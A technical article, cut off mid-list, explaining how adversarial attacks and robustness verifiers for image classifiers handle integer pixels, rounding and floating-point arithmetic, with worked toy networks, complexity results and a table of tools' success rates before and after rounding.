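# Testing and Verifying Neural Networks over Continuous and Discrete Inputs

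## What attacks and proofs on neural networks work with

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by what they show, handwritten marks into the digits 0 to 9, or reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Engineers choose the form of a calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it until it gives the right class for most of a large collection of examples. Such a classifier can be very accurate on new photographs and still fail on a slightly altered copy of one it gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports finding such copies, with changes that were hard to see, for every image tried on every network studied, and calls them adversarial examples.

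A program that searches for adversarial examples is called an attack, even when the network's own developer runs it. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists near a given input. Both need a mathematical description of the network and its inputs, which usually treats the input as a list of real numbers and the calculation as exact. In practice, a picture file contains whole numbers, a sentence consists of words, and the chip rounds most results.

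### From a file to a prediction

Take a colour photograph 299 pixels wide and 299 high, the size that Inception-v3, a much-studied image network, accepts. The file holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, the strengths of red, green and blue, which makes 268,203 numbers. Write *d* for the whole list. Networks handle numbers of that size badly, so a small preprocessing step, the normaliser *T*, rescales them to a vector *v* = *T*(*d*), and the network *g* works on *v*. The classifier that a user meets is both steps together:

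f(d) = g(T(d))

The notation comes from Bu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Taking Care of the Discretization Problem*, who stress that most attacks target *g* while anyone who uploads a picture is dealing with *f*. They also found no standard normaliser. Their examples include two for the same network, one from ZOO, an attack program, and one from Keras, a software library for neural networks. The choice changes the meaning of any distance measured after normalisation. One level, the step from one stored value to the next, comes out at a different size each time:

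| Normaliser, for a stored value *i* | Where it occurs | Size of one level afterwards | A change of 0.01, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i*/255 − 0.5 | Inception-v3 in ZOO | 1/255, about 0.0039 | 2.55 |
| 2*i*/255 − 1 | Inception-v3 in Keras | 2/255, about 0.0078 | 1.275 |
| *i* − mean of the training images | VGG and ResNet networks in Keras | 1 | 0.01 |

"Robust to changes of 0.01" could therefore mean about two and a half levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, or a hundredth of a level if they run from 0 to 255. Below, pixels run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255.

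*What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) points out that images remain discrete after their pixels are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each coordinate still has only 256 possible values, and 0.5 is not one of them because it would need a stored value of 127.5. Saving an arbitrary real vector as an image file therefore requires rounding, and normalising the rounded file does not give back the original vector. The paper examined 25 attack papers from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% of them produced outputs that no ordinary image file can hold.

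A sentence goes through a similar pipeline. A program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. A table then maps each number to a vector of real numbers, called an embedding, and the rest of the network works on the embeddings. Pixel values 100 and 101 are almost the same shade, but tokens 100 and 101 may be unrelated, and a point halfway between two embeddings usually isn't the embedding of any token. The guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly classes images as a continuous domain and text as a discrete one. Both are stored as discrete values, but the steps between pixel values are small enough that people can often treat images as continuous.

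### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and passes the results through an activation function. The most common activation is ReLU(*a*) = max(0, *a*), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases.

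Consider an "image" of two grey pixels with stored values 51 and 204. Dividing by 255 gives *v* = (0.2, 0.8). The network's hidden layer has two units:

- Unit 1 computes *v*₁ + *v*₂ − 0.5 = 0.5, and ReLU leaves *z*₁ = 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes 2*v*₁ − *v*₂ + 0.1 = −0.3, and ReLU turns this into *z*₂ = 0.

The output layer gives each class a score, also known as a logit. Class A gets 2*z*₁ − *z*₂ = 1.00 and class B gets *z*₁ + *z*₂ + 0.49 = 0.99. The highest score wins, so the prediction is A. (Many networks add a final function, softmax, that turns scores into probabilities. It does not change which class comes first.)

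The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If A is correct here, the margin is 0.01. A positive margin means a correct prediction, so a correct prediction is robust to a set of input changes if the margin stays positive for all of them. For small changes to this image, unit 2 stays at zero and the margin is *v*₁ + *v*₂ − 0.99.

### Distances and adversarial examples

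An adversarial example is an input that lies within a stated distance of a correctly classified input but is classified differently by the network. The definition therefore depends on how distance is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it still allows small changes to every pixel. None matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

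Suppose an attack on the two-pixel image lowers both pixels by 1.4 levels, to 49.6 and 202.6. The L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 1.98 levels and the L-infinity distance is 1.4 levels. The margin falls to −0.001, and the prediction flips to B. Image files store whole levels, so the pixels are rounded to 50 and 203, which raises the margin to 0.002 and changes the prediction back to A. The unrounded point is therefore a real-valued adversarial example of *g* that does not fool the whole classifier *f*. The stored values 50 and 202 give a margin of −0.002 and do fool *f*, so they form an integer adversarial example.

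Finding such points in a large network takes calculus. The gradient of a network's error with respect to its input tells an attacker, for every pixel, which direction makes the error worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every pixel by the same small amount ε in its worse direction:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the error)

In the two-pixel network, that means lowering both pixels equally, as above. They explain that tiny changes do so much harm because their effects add up. If a unit has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, this change can shift its result by ε·*m*·*n*. The limit ε does not grow with the size of the image, but *n* does, so the total shift can be large in an image with 268,203 coordinates. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception-v3 give any class they chose by changing only the last bit of each pixel,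 which changes its value by one level.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker picked in advance, which is harder. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which is needed to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, and typically can only submit inputs and read the scores or the predicted class. A gray-box attacker falls in between. Access to the normaliser also counts as knowledge. Bu and colleagues reclassify several supposedly black-box attacks as gray-box because the attacks' code calls the target's own normaliser.

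Researchers have long known about the mismatch between real vectors and stored pixels. Szegedy and colleagues searched over all real vectors with coordinates between 0 and 1 and did not discuss rounding. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that 8-bit images discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, and argued that a classifier ought to ignore changes below that size. Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to "slightly degrade" an adversarial example, but considered the effect too big to ignore for changes as small as theirs, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Later measurements found much heavier losses for many attack programs than Carlini and Wagner expected, which supports their decision to test after rounding.

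### What an attack can show and what a verifier can show

A successful attack produces an input that anyone with the network can run to see the wrong answer. An unsuccessful attack is only weak evidence that no such input exists. For example, a defence called defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened probabilities, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried. They found that the retrained network's scores had grown so large that the softmax probabilities, computed in 32-bit arithmetic, often rounded to exactly 0 or 1. The gradient then rounded to zero, so the older attacks had no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still existed.

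A verifier tries to prove that the margin is positive for every input in a set, such as all vectors within L2 distance ε of a given image. The simplest method bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin never changes by more than *L* per unit of L2 distance (*L* is a Lipschitz constant), then a margin larger than *L*·ε at the given image cannot reach zero within distance ε. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes this check, which takes milliseconds per input.

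On the two-pixel network, this check gives a correct but conservative bound. Near the image, the margin changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, but where unit 2 is active and unit 1 is not, it changes by as much as √20, about 4.47. A single constant for the whole input space has to be the larger number, so the check can guarantee robustness only up to 0.01/4.47, or about 0.57 levels. The nearest real-valued point with a zero margin is 1.80 levels away, which lies between this bound and the 1.98 levels of the attack above. Carlini and Wagner describe proofs as giving a lower bound on robustness and attacks as giving an upper bound.

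A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier proves every true property, given enough time. The Lipschitz check is sound but not complete, because it cannot certify the image at a radius of one level even though the property holds there. Either guarantee is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that any heuristic attack becomes a complete verifier if "nothing found" is read as "proved", because the attack will find nothing where no adversarial example exists. Such a verifier is unsound, and even its completeness depends on running the search on the network as it will actually run.

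Having both properties takes a lot of computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network. Every known complete method can therefore take exponentially long in bad cases. Completeness also applies only to the set of inputs and the function given to the verifier. If the set is all real vectors within an L-infinity distance of 1.5 levels of the two-pixel image, a complete verifier will correctly report a failure, even though the network gives the right answer for every storable image in that set.

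### Three arithmetics

The calculation above used exact real numbers, as most papers do. Real numbers are convenient for proofs because their addition obeys the rules of algebra.

Computers usually run networks in floating point. A floating-point number has the form *s* · 2^*e*, with a fixed number of bits for the significand *s* and for the exponent *e*. The common 32-bit format, float32, gives 23 bits to the significand and 8 to the exponent; float64 gives 52 and 11, and newer hardware also offers 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The computer rounds any result that does not fit, so some rules of ordinary algebra no longer hold. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can also get different results. Manino and colleagues show that the activation function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which never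 decreases in real arithmetic, gives 0.9375 at 15 in float32 and slightly less at an input about three millionths higher. These effects are harmless in the two-pixel network, where the float32 number nearest to 0.2 is off by about three billionths and the margin is 0.01.

Low-bit integers are coarser. To save memory and time, engineers often convert a trained network into a quantised one, which stores each number as a small integer multiplied by a shared step size. Real schemes choose the step carefully, often separately for each layer, but a crude scheme shows the effect better. Signed 8-bit integers with a step of 1/32 throughout cover the range from −4 to just under 4. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 become 6/32 and 26/32, which still add up to 1, so unit 1 still gives 0.5 and unit 2 still gives 0. But the bias of 0.49 becomes 16/32, so both classes score 1.00, the margin is zero, and the prediction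 depends on how the code breaks ties.

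## Choosing which inputs and which arithmetic a claim covers

In the two-pixel network, rounding the pixels undid an attack, and rounding one bias eliminated the margin. Anyone who tests or certifies a network therefore has to decide, before running any tool, which inputs the claim covers and which arithmetic the network runs in.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define a property of a network by a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs, and an "interpretation", meaning the arithmetic used to compute the network. The same network can have a property under one interpretation and lack it under another, so a claim that leaves out the interpretation is incomplete. A complete claim might read, "For every image file whose 3,072 stored values each differ from those of test image 17 by at most 8, this network,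 running in float32 under this version of this software on a CPU, answers 'ship'." Most verifiers instead prove that the network would answer "ship" for every real vector within 8/255 of the image if it were computed in exact arithmetic.

### One network with two right answers

Take a network with a single input *x*, a pixel's stored value, and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 201) + ReLU(201 − 2x) − 0.5

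The network's answer counts as correct when its output *f* is positive. At most one of its two units is above zero for any input *x*, so their sum is |2*x* − 201|, and *f*(*x*) = |2*x* − 201| − 0.5. Suppose the original pixel is 100 and the radius is one level. The storable values are 99, 100 and 101, where *f* is 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the network is robust on the integer grid. But *f* is negative everywhere between 100.25 and 100.75, reaching −0.5 at 100.5. The network is therefore not robust on the continuous box from 99 to 101, though it fails only at values that an image file with integer pixel values cannot store.

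The grid is a subset of the box, and the rules for carrying a result from one to the other follow from that, as long as the network and its arithmetic stay the same:

| Result in hand | Consequence for the other set |
|---|---|
| Proof over the continuous box | The grid inside the box is robust too |
| Integer adversarial example | The box contains a counterexample too |
| Proof over the integer grid | None: the box may still fail |
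| Real-valued adversarial example off the grid | None: the grid may still be robust |

The first two rules require every stored image to lie inside the box after normalisation. Rounding during normalisation can push a value at the edge just outside, so a careful user widens the box slightly.

Failures of the last kind are common. Bu and colleagues ran MIPVerify, a verifier, on 100 images of handwritten digits. It found counterexamples for 42 of them, but none was still a counterexample after rounding. They conclude that all five complete verifiers in their study are no longer complete for classifiers of stored images. These results don't show that the 42 images are robust on the grid, because rounding a counterexample tests only one of a great many storable images. In the two-pixel example, the rounded point was not adversarial, but an integer point next to it was.

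A proof over the integer grid at the network's own input can miss values the network receives. For example, if a program shrinks a large photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels without rounding the averages, the network receives values between the grid levels. The user can then either prove the claim over the box, or treat the shrinking step as part of the normaliser and start the proof from the original file.

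### Converting a radius and counting the images

Papers usually state an L-infinity radius as a fraction of the pixel range. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest change that a file can hold is

k = ⌊255 · ε⌋ levels,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A radius of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, so the grid radius is 76. An attack that raises a black pixel by the full 0.3 lands on 76.5. Rounding up to 77 breaks the limit, because 77/255 is 0.302, and rounding down weakens the attack by half a level. Bu and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 digits with the one-step sign-of-the-gradient attack. At 0.3 it succeeded on 98.61% of the images before rounding and 98.58% after, a loss of three images. At 76/255 it lost none and succeeded on 98.55%.

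That loss is tiny because half a level is small next to 76. At a radius of 0.01, or 2.55 levels, the grid radius is 2, and rounding down removes more than a fifth of the box's width. This reduction doesn't weaken a claim about stored images, because the smaller box contains the same grid points as the larger one, and it is easier to prove robust. With another normaliser, the user divides the radius by the size of one level after normalisation. For the Keras version of Inception-v3, where a level is 2/255, a radius of 0.3 is 38.25 levels and becomes 38.

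The gain is smaller under the L2 distance. The squared L2 distance between two stored images, measured in levels, is always a whole number. A radius of 0.5 is 127.5 levels, whose square is 16,256.25, so the user can lower the radius only to the square root of 16,256, or about 127.499 levels.

The grid is finite, but trying every image on it is practical only for very small sets. At a radius of 8/255, each stored value can take up to 17 values, the original and eight on either side. (Values near 0 or 255 have fewer: a stored 3 can only become 0 to 11.) A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 stored values, so the grid holds up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. If an attacker may instead change just one of the 3,072 values, to anything from 0 to 255, there are 783,360 altered images, and a computer that classifies 10,000 a second can check them all in 78 seconds. With two changed values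 there are about 307 billion, and the same computer needs nearly a year.

### Writing down the arithmetic

A result in one arithmetic may not hold in another, even at a single input. Carrying a proof over requires a bound on the difference between the two calculations. Suppose the margins in the two arithmetics differ by at most δ at every input in the set. If the margin in the first arithmetic is above δ throughout the set, the margin in the second is positive throughout. If the margin in the first is below −δ at some input, the network misclassifies that input in both.

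The one-pixel network shows what can happen when the margin is too small. If a chip computes *f* in whole numbers, the 2 and the 201 stay the same, but the 0.5 must be rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding down makes *f* 3, 1 and 1 on the three storable inputs, so the network stays robust. Rounding up makes *f* 0 at both 100 and 101, so the claim is false. The rule gives no guarantee here because the margin must be larger than δ, and both δ and the smallest margin on the grid are 0.5. Finding δ for a real network in floating point takes much more work, which later sections cover.

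Szász and colleagues object that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the full-precision model, which they consider the wrong thing to verify. Proving properties of the running program is difficult, partly because verifiers usually read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX leaves out implementation details that such a proof would need. The few studies that attempt these proofs mostly write the network as a C program.

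VNN-LIB, the standard format for putting questions to verifiers, has begun to make users state their assumptions about arithmetic. Version 1.0 had no way to say which type of number the network uses. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires the user to declare a type, such as float32 or int32, for every input and output. A user who chooses the new type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Many existing verifiers already made this assumption without stating it.

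A question declared over float32 inputs also covers inputs that are not stored images, because there are about 1.07 billion float32 numbers from 0 to 1 and a stored pixel can take only 256 values. One way to limit the question to stored images is to build the normaliser into the network file and declare an integer input.

A tolerance can also change the input set unintentionally. Suppose the claim is that the one-pixel network is correct from 99.8 to 100.2. This is true, since its smallest output in that range is 0.1. But if a checker accepts counterexamples that miss the range by up to 0.1, it will accept the input 100.3, where the output is −0.1. A proof and a counterexample for the same claim then both count as right. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, found that earlier rules of this annual verifier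 contest allowed such contradictions in principle, although their numerical tolerance served only to absorb rounding. In 2026 the organisers checked every input against the original condition with no tolerance, and ran it in one fixed version of the software. They kept a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs. A counterexample that needed this tolerance still earned points, but could not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

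### What the question costs in the worst case

A verifier must determine whether any input in the set makes the network give a wrong output. Complexity theory describes how the work for such a question grows with its size. A question is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the question's size. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete question.

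The obvious hint is the counterexample itself. Katz and colleagues used that argument in 2017 for exact networks, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a hole in it. An exact network accepts any real number, and real numbers can have endlessly many digits. Nobody had shown that a counterexample short enough to serve as a hint must exist. Sälzer and Lange's proof uses a different hint:

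1. Guess, for each ReLU unit, whether it is active (its input is zero or more) or inactive.
2. Replace each active unit by a plain copy of its input and each inactive one by 0. The whole network is now a linear function.
3. Write down linear inequalities saying that the guesses are right, that the input lies in the set and that the output is wrong.
4. Solve these inequalities. This is a linear program, and computers can solve those in polynomial time.

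If we guess that the first unit in the one-pixel network is active and the second is not, then *x* must be above 100.5 and *f* becomes 2*x* − 201.5. This is zero or less when *x* is at most 100.75, so every *x* above 100.5 and up to 100.75 is a counterexample. The opposite guess finds the counterexamples from 100.25 up to 100.5. If both units are active, *x* can only be 100.5, and both cannot be inactive. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ such combinations, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the question can be answered in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange also fill the gap in the 2017 argument, because a solvable linear program always has a solution with reasonably few digits.

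The proof that the question is as hard as any in NP translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into it. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. For images, the construction starts from an all-black image with one pixel per variable and a radius of one level, so each stored value is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The clause above becomes ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*), which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it does not. The network adds up these terms and subtracts 0.5, and its answer again counts as correct when the result is positive. The network then fails only on solutions of the puzzle, so finding an adversarial example means solving it.

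On the continuous box, an attacker could choose greys between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange prevent this with an extra output, ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) − ½, which must equal zero and does so only at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. This output has the same V shape as in the one-pixel network, and it restricts the continuous question to discrete inputs. The problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer, and also when all weights and biases come from three values.

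For a quantised network of fixed precision, a counterexample can itself serve as the hint, because it has a fixed number of bits and a computer can read it, run the network and check the output. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) uses this to prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete here too. The 3SAT construction carries over because it needs only simple numbers such as ½ and 1, which any sensible format stores exactly. The problem is also in NP when the inputs lie on an integer grid and the network is computed exactly, since the list of pixel values is a short hint.

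This contradicts a common belief that quantisation makes verification harder in principle. The belief goes back to Henzinger and colleagues, who proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard and concluded that it is harder than verifying exact ones. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers think it is larger. But the theorem rests on two assumptions that ordinary robustness questions do not make.

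Henzinger and colleagues write the output condition in a bit-vector logic, which can combine numbers bit by bit with "and", "or" and "not" and test the results for equality. Robustness needs only linear comparisons between scores, and they acknowledge that their logic is strictly richer. They place no condition on the inputs. Their problem statement also specifies how many bits each number has, and writes that width in binary. A width of 2³⁰ takes only 31 binary digits to write down, but each neuron's value then takes up 134 million bytes.

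The proof encodes logic puzzles that contain "for all" as well as "there exists". With *k* "for all" variables there are 2ᵏ combinations to check, so each neuron gets 2ᵏ bits, one per combination, and the bitwise condition tests them all at once. An 8-bit neuron can handle three such variables.

Alsmann and colleagues separate the assumptions, with these results:

| Network and arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
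|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not covered |
| Quantised, fixed precision | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width part of the question, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width part of the question, general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, upper bound NEXPTIME |

(NEXPTIME is a still larger class, which allows exponentially long hints.) Their results show that the jump to PSPACE requires both the richer language for conditions and variable bit width, though in their introduction they attribute it to the language. With fixed precision, the bit-vector language adds nothing to the complexity class.

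The entries for linear conditions with a variable width rest on a weaker argument than the others. The proof assumes that a short input always suffices as a hint, but this can fail. Suppose a network halves its input, and we want a positive input whose output is zero. If the fixed-point format rounds half of its smallest positive number down to zero, that smallest number is the only answer, and writing it out in full takes as many digits as the format allows. A better proof may well establish the result. The problem does not arise for the 8-bit and 32-bit formats of real hardware, because their width is fixed.

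Alsmann and colleagues also conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over existing real-valued ones. This is optimistic because, although two NP-complete questions translate into each other in polynomial time, the translation can require a lot of computation and the best methods for one may suit the other badly. Henzinger and colleagues explain why quantised verification is slow without relying on their theorem. In exact arithmetic, a single guess about which ReLUs are active leaves a linear program that covers infinitely many inputs. Rounding turns each activation function into a staircase, with up to 256 steps for an 8-bit unit. Each step is a separate case, so the linear program loses most of its advantage.

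## Making adversarial images that survive rounding to integers

Testers usually run attacks before attempting a proof, because a single adversarial example disproves the claim and searching for one takes far less computation. If the claim covers stored images, the adversarial example must have integer pixel values. This is difficult for the most effective attacks because they follow the network's gradient, which describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, while a pixel in an image file can change by no less than one level. Some of these attacks still produce integer images. Others stop so close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the margin is zero, that rounding moves the image back to the correct side.

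### Attacks that stay within a fixed radius

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. If the original image has integer pixel values and ε is a whole number of levels, the result can be stored without rounding, provided the program clips values to the range 0 to 255. In their best-known example, a photograph shown to GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

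The two-pixel network from the first section shows how coarse such steps are. Its input pixels are stored as 51 and 204, and it switches to answer B when they add up to 252 or less. FGSM with an ε of one level gives 50 and 203, which add up to 253, so the attack fails. With an ε of two levels, it gives 49 and 202, so the attack succeeds.

A single step relies on the gradient staying the same all the way to the edge of the box. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

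next image = clip(current image + α · sign(gradient of the error))

The clip function keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. The attack is called the basic iterative method (BIM) or I-FGSM. Pixels were whole numbers throughout and the step size α was one level, so every intermediate image could be saved directly to a file. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a radius of 8 levels and 20 for a radius of 16. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception-v3 even at the smallest radius, two levels. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at radii below 48 levels.

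Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop as BIM with any step size, and it commonly starts from a random point inside the box. Bu and colleagues list it among the attacks whose randomness prevents the user from controlling where the steps land. A pixel that starts at 51.37 and moves by whole levels keeps its 0.37 until the clipping step removes it. Rounding the random starting point and using a whole-level step and radius fixes this, and amounts to running BIM from several starting images.

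Sign steps of a whole level suit L-infinity limits but are too large for small L2 limits. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 photograph by one level produces an L2 change of 2.03, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 0.32 to change that network's answer. L2 versions of PGD therefore drop the sign function and scale the whole gradient to a chosen length, so each pixel value changes by its own fraction of a level.

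### Attacks that look for the nearest adversarial example

Other attacks have no radius at all and search for the smallest change that works. The best known, which most papers call C&W after Carlini and Wagner, looks for a change δ to the image *x* that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. The second is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target class. The number κ sets the margin by which the target's score must exceed the others, and Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0. With that setting, the second term stops falling as soon as the target's score matches the highest of the others. Only the distance term is then left, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles almost exactly on the decision boundary.

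The constant *c* balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest *c* that produces an adversarial image usually gives the one closest to the original, so they ran 20 rounds of binary search for it, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and searched over *w*. This search can reach any real value between 0 and 1 and doesn't favour multiples of 1/255.

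DeepFool, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it, has the same aim for untargeted attacks. It treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest point where two classes tie, and repeats from there until the class changes. Near the two-pixel image the margin is linear, so the first step lands exactly on a tie, at pixel values 49.725 and 202.725. A tiny push further gives a real-valued adversarial example at an L2 distance of 1.80 levels. Rounding to the nearest integers gives 50 and 203, which the network classifies as A again. An attack that lowers both pixels equally has to lower them by more than 1.5 levels to survive rounding.

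### How much rounding can undo

For a linear model the worst case has a simple formula. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with weights *w*ᵢ. Rounding to the nearest integer moves each pixel by at most half a level, or 1/510, so

change in margin ≤ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) / 510

FGSM shifts a linear model's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so at worst rounding acts like a half-level FGSM attack in the opposite direction. In the two-pixel network the weights add up to 2, so rounding can shift the margin by at most 0.0039. The attack in the first section reached a margin of only −0.001, and rounding undid it. C&W with κ = 0.004, just above the bound, lowers both pixels by about 1.8 levels, to 49.2 and 202.2, and the rounded image still fools the network. In a deep network the bound is only a guide, because the margin is linear only over small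 regions.

When an attack starts from a stored image, rounding to the nearest integer erases any change of less than half a level. The rounding error at that pixel is the attacker's change with the sign reversed, so these errors are not random. If every change is under half a level, rounding restores the original image. Rounding errors that were independent of the weights would mostly cancel. With 268,203 weights of equal size, the worst-case effect of rounding is about 900 times the typical effect of random rounding errors.

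What matters is therefore the size of the change per pixel. An L2 change of 0.5 spread over the 299 × 299 × 3 values of an ImageNet photograph averages about 0.25 levels per value (as a root mean square). A change of 1.5 spread over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit averages about 14 levels. The average L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner report work out as follows, in levels per value:

| Attack | MNIST digits (784 values) | CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values) | ImageNet photographs (268,203 values) |
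|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, easiest wrong class | 12.4 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| C&W, random target class | 16.0 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| DeepFool | 19.2 | 3.9 | 0.45 |

Rounding causes minor problems on the left of this table and severe ones on the right. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports the same pattern. Requiring its attacks to output integers made almost no difference when the changes to the images were large, as on MNIST. Rounding hurt the iterative attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, and both C&W and an L2 version of PGD failed with rounding where they had succeeded without it.

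The averages also limit how many values can differ between a photograph and a nearby stored image. An L2 distance of 0.32 is 81.6 levels, or about 6,659 when squared. Each value that differs adds at least 1 to the squared distance, so a stored image at this distance can differ from the original in at most 6,659 values, or one in 40. A gradient attack makes tiny changes to nearly all the values. The nearest integer image instead differs by whole levels in a few of them, and rounding each value separately is a poor way to find it.

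### Twenty tools before and after rounding

The largest measurement of these losses is the study by Bu and colleagues. They first read the papers, and where necessary the code, of 35 methods (25 attacks and 10 verifiers). For each method, they checked whether it searches over integers, whether it handles rounding if it doesn't, and whether the user could avoid the problem by changing a setting.

The journal version is inconsistent about the totals. In its detailed analysis, two methods work on integers (BIM and the verifier DSGMK) and 33 work on real numbers. Of those 33, five deal with rounding and 28 do not. Its abstract and discussion still use the figures from the earlier preprint, which counted only BIM as working on integers and so had 34 real-valued methods, 29 of which did not deal with rounding. Both versions list 23 methods as offering no setting that would solve the problem, but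 one of the 23 is DSGMK. By either count, about four in five methods ignored rounding.

In the second part they ran 20 tools whose code was public. They used the official code, its default settings and, where a tool came with one, its own target network. Attacks were targeted unless the tool could only do untargeted ones. For ImageNet they drew 100 classes at random and took one image from each, choosing images that four standard networks all classified correctly. For MNIST the number of images ranged from 20 to 10,000, depending on the speed of the tool. They converted each output back to integers with the tool's own conversion code, ran the classifier again, and computed

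gap = (success rate before rounding − success rate after rounding) / success rate before rounding

The gap is the share of successful attacks that fail after rounding. Kurakin and colleagues had already used a similar measure, the "destruction rate", for images they printed and photographed with a phone.

| Tool | Type | Data | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | white-box attack | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
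| FGSM | white-box attack | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% | 0.03% |
| L-BFGS | white-box attack, nearest example | ImageNet | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| DeepFool | white-box attack, nearest example | ImageNet | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| C&W (L2) | white-box attack, nearest example | ImageNet | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| GenAttack | black-box attack, genetic algorithm | ImageNet | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| NES-PGD | black-box attack, PGD with estimated gradients | ImageNet | 100% | 53% | 47% |
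| ZOO | black-box attack, estimated gradients | ImageNet | 58% | 6% | 90% |
| Planet | verifier | MNIST | 100% | 46% | 54% |
| MIPVerify | verifier | MNIST | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepPoly | verifier | MNIST | 45% | 44% | 2.2% |

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some of their successes, eight lost more than half, and six lost more than 70%. The two verifiers with large losses return counterexamples, and nothing in their method keeps these away from the boundary. Unlike the other rows, the DeepPoly row compares the tool's results at a radius of 0.3 with those at 76/255, without rounding any counterexamples.

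Foolbox, a widely used attack library, also implements BIM, but by default it finished with a binary search between the original and adversarial images to find the exact boundary. Turning on this search raised the gap for BIM from 0 to 90%, and the same happened with MBIM, a version of BIM with momentum. The attacks were otherwise unchanged, so moving the image back to the boundary caused the increase.

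Bu and colleagues then tried to rescue the affected tools by changing their settings. FGSM needed only the whole-level radius described earlier. The four affected verifiers had no suitable setting. For the other nine tools they tried three strategies:

- Fixing the step size helped NES-PGD and DBA, an attack that sees only the predicted class, but not GenAttack or Bandits, which also estimates gradients.
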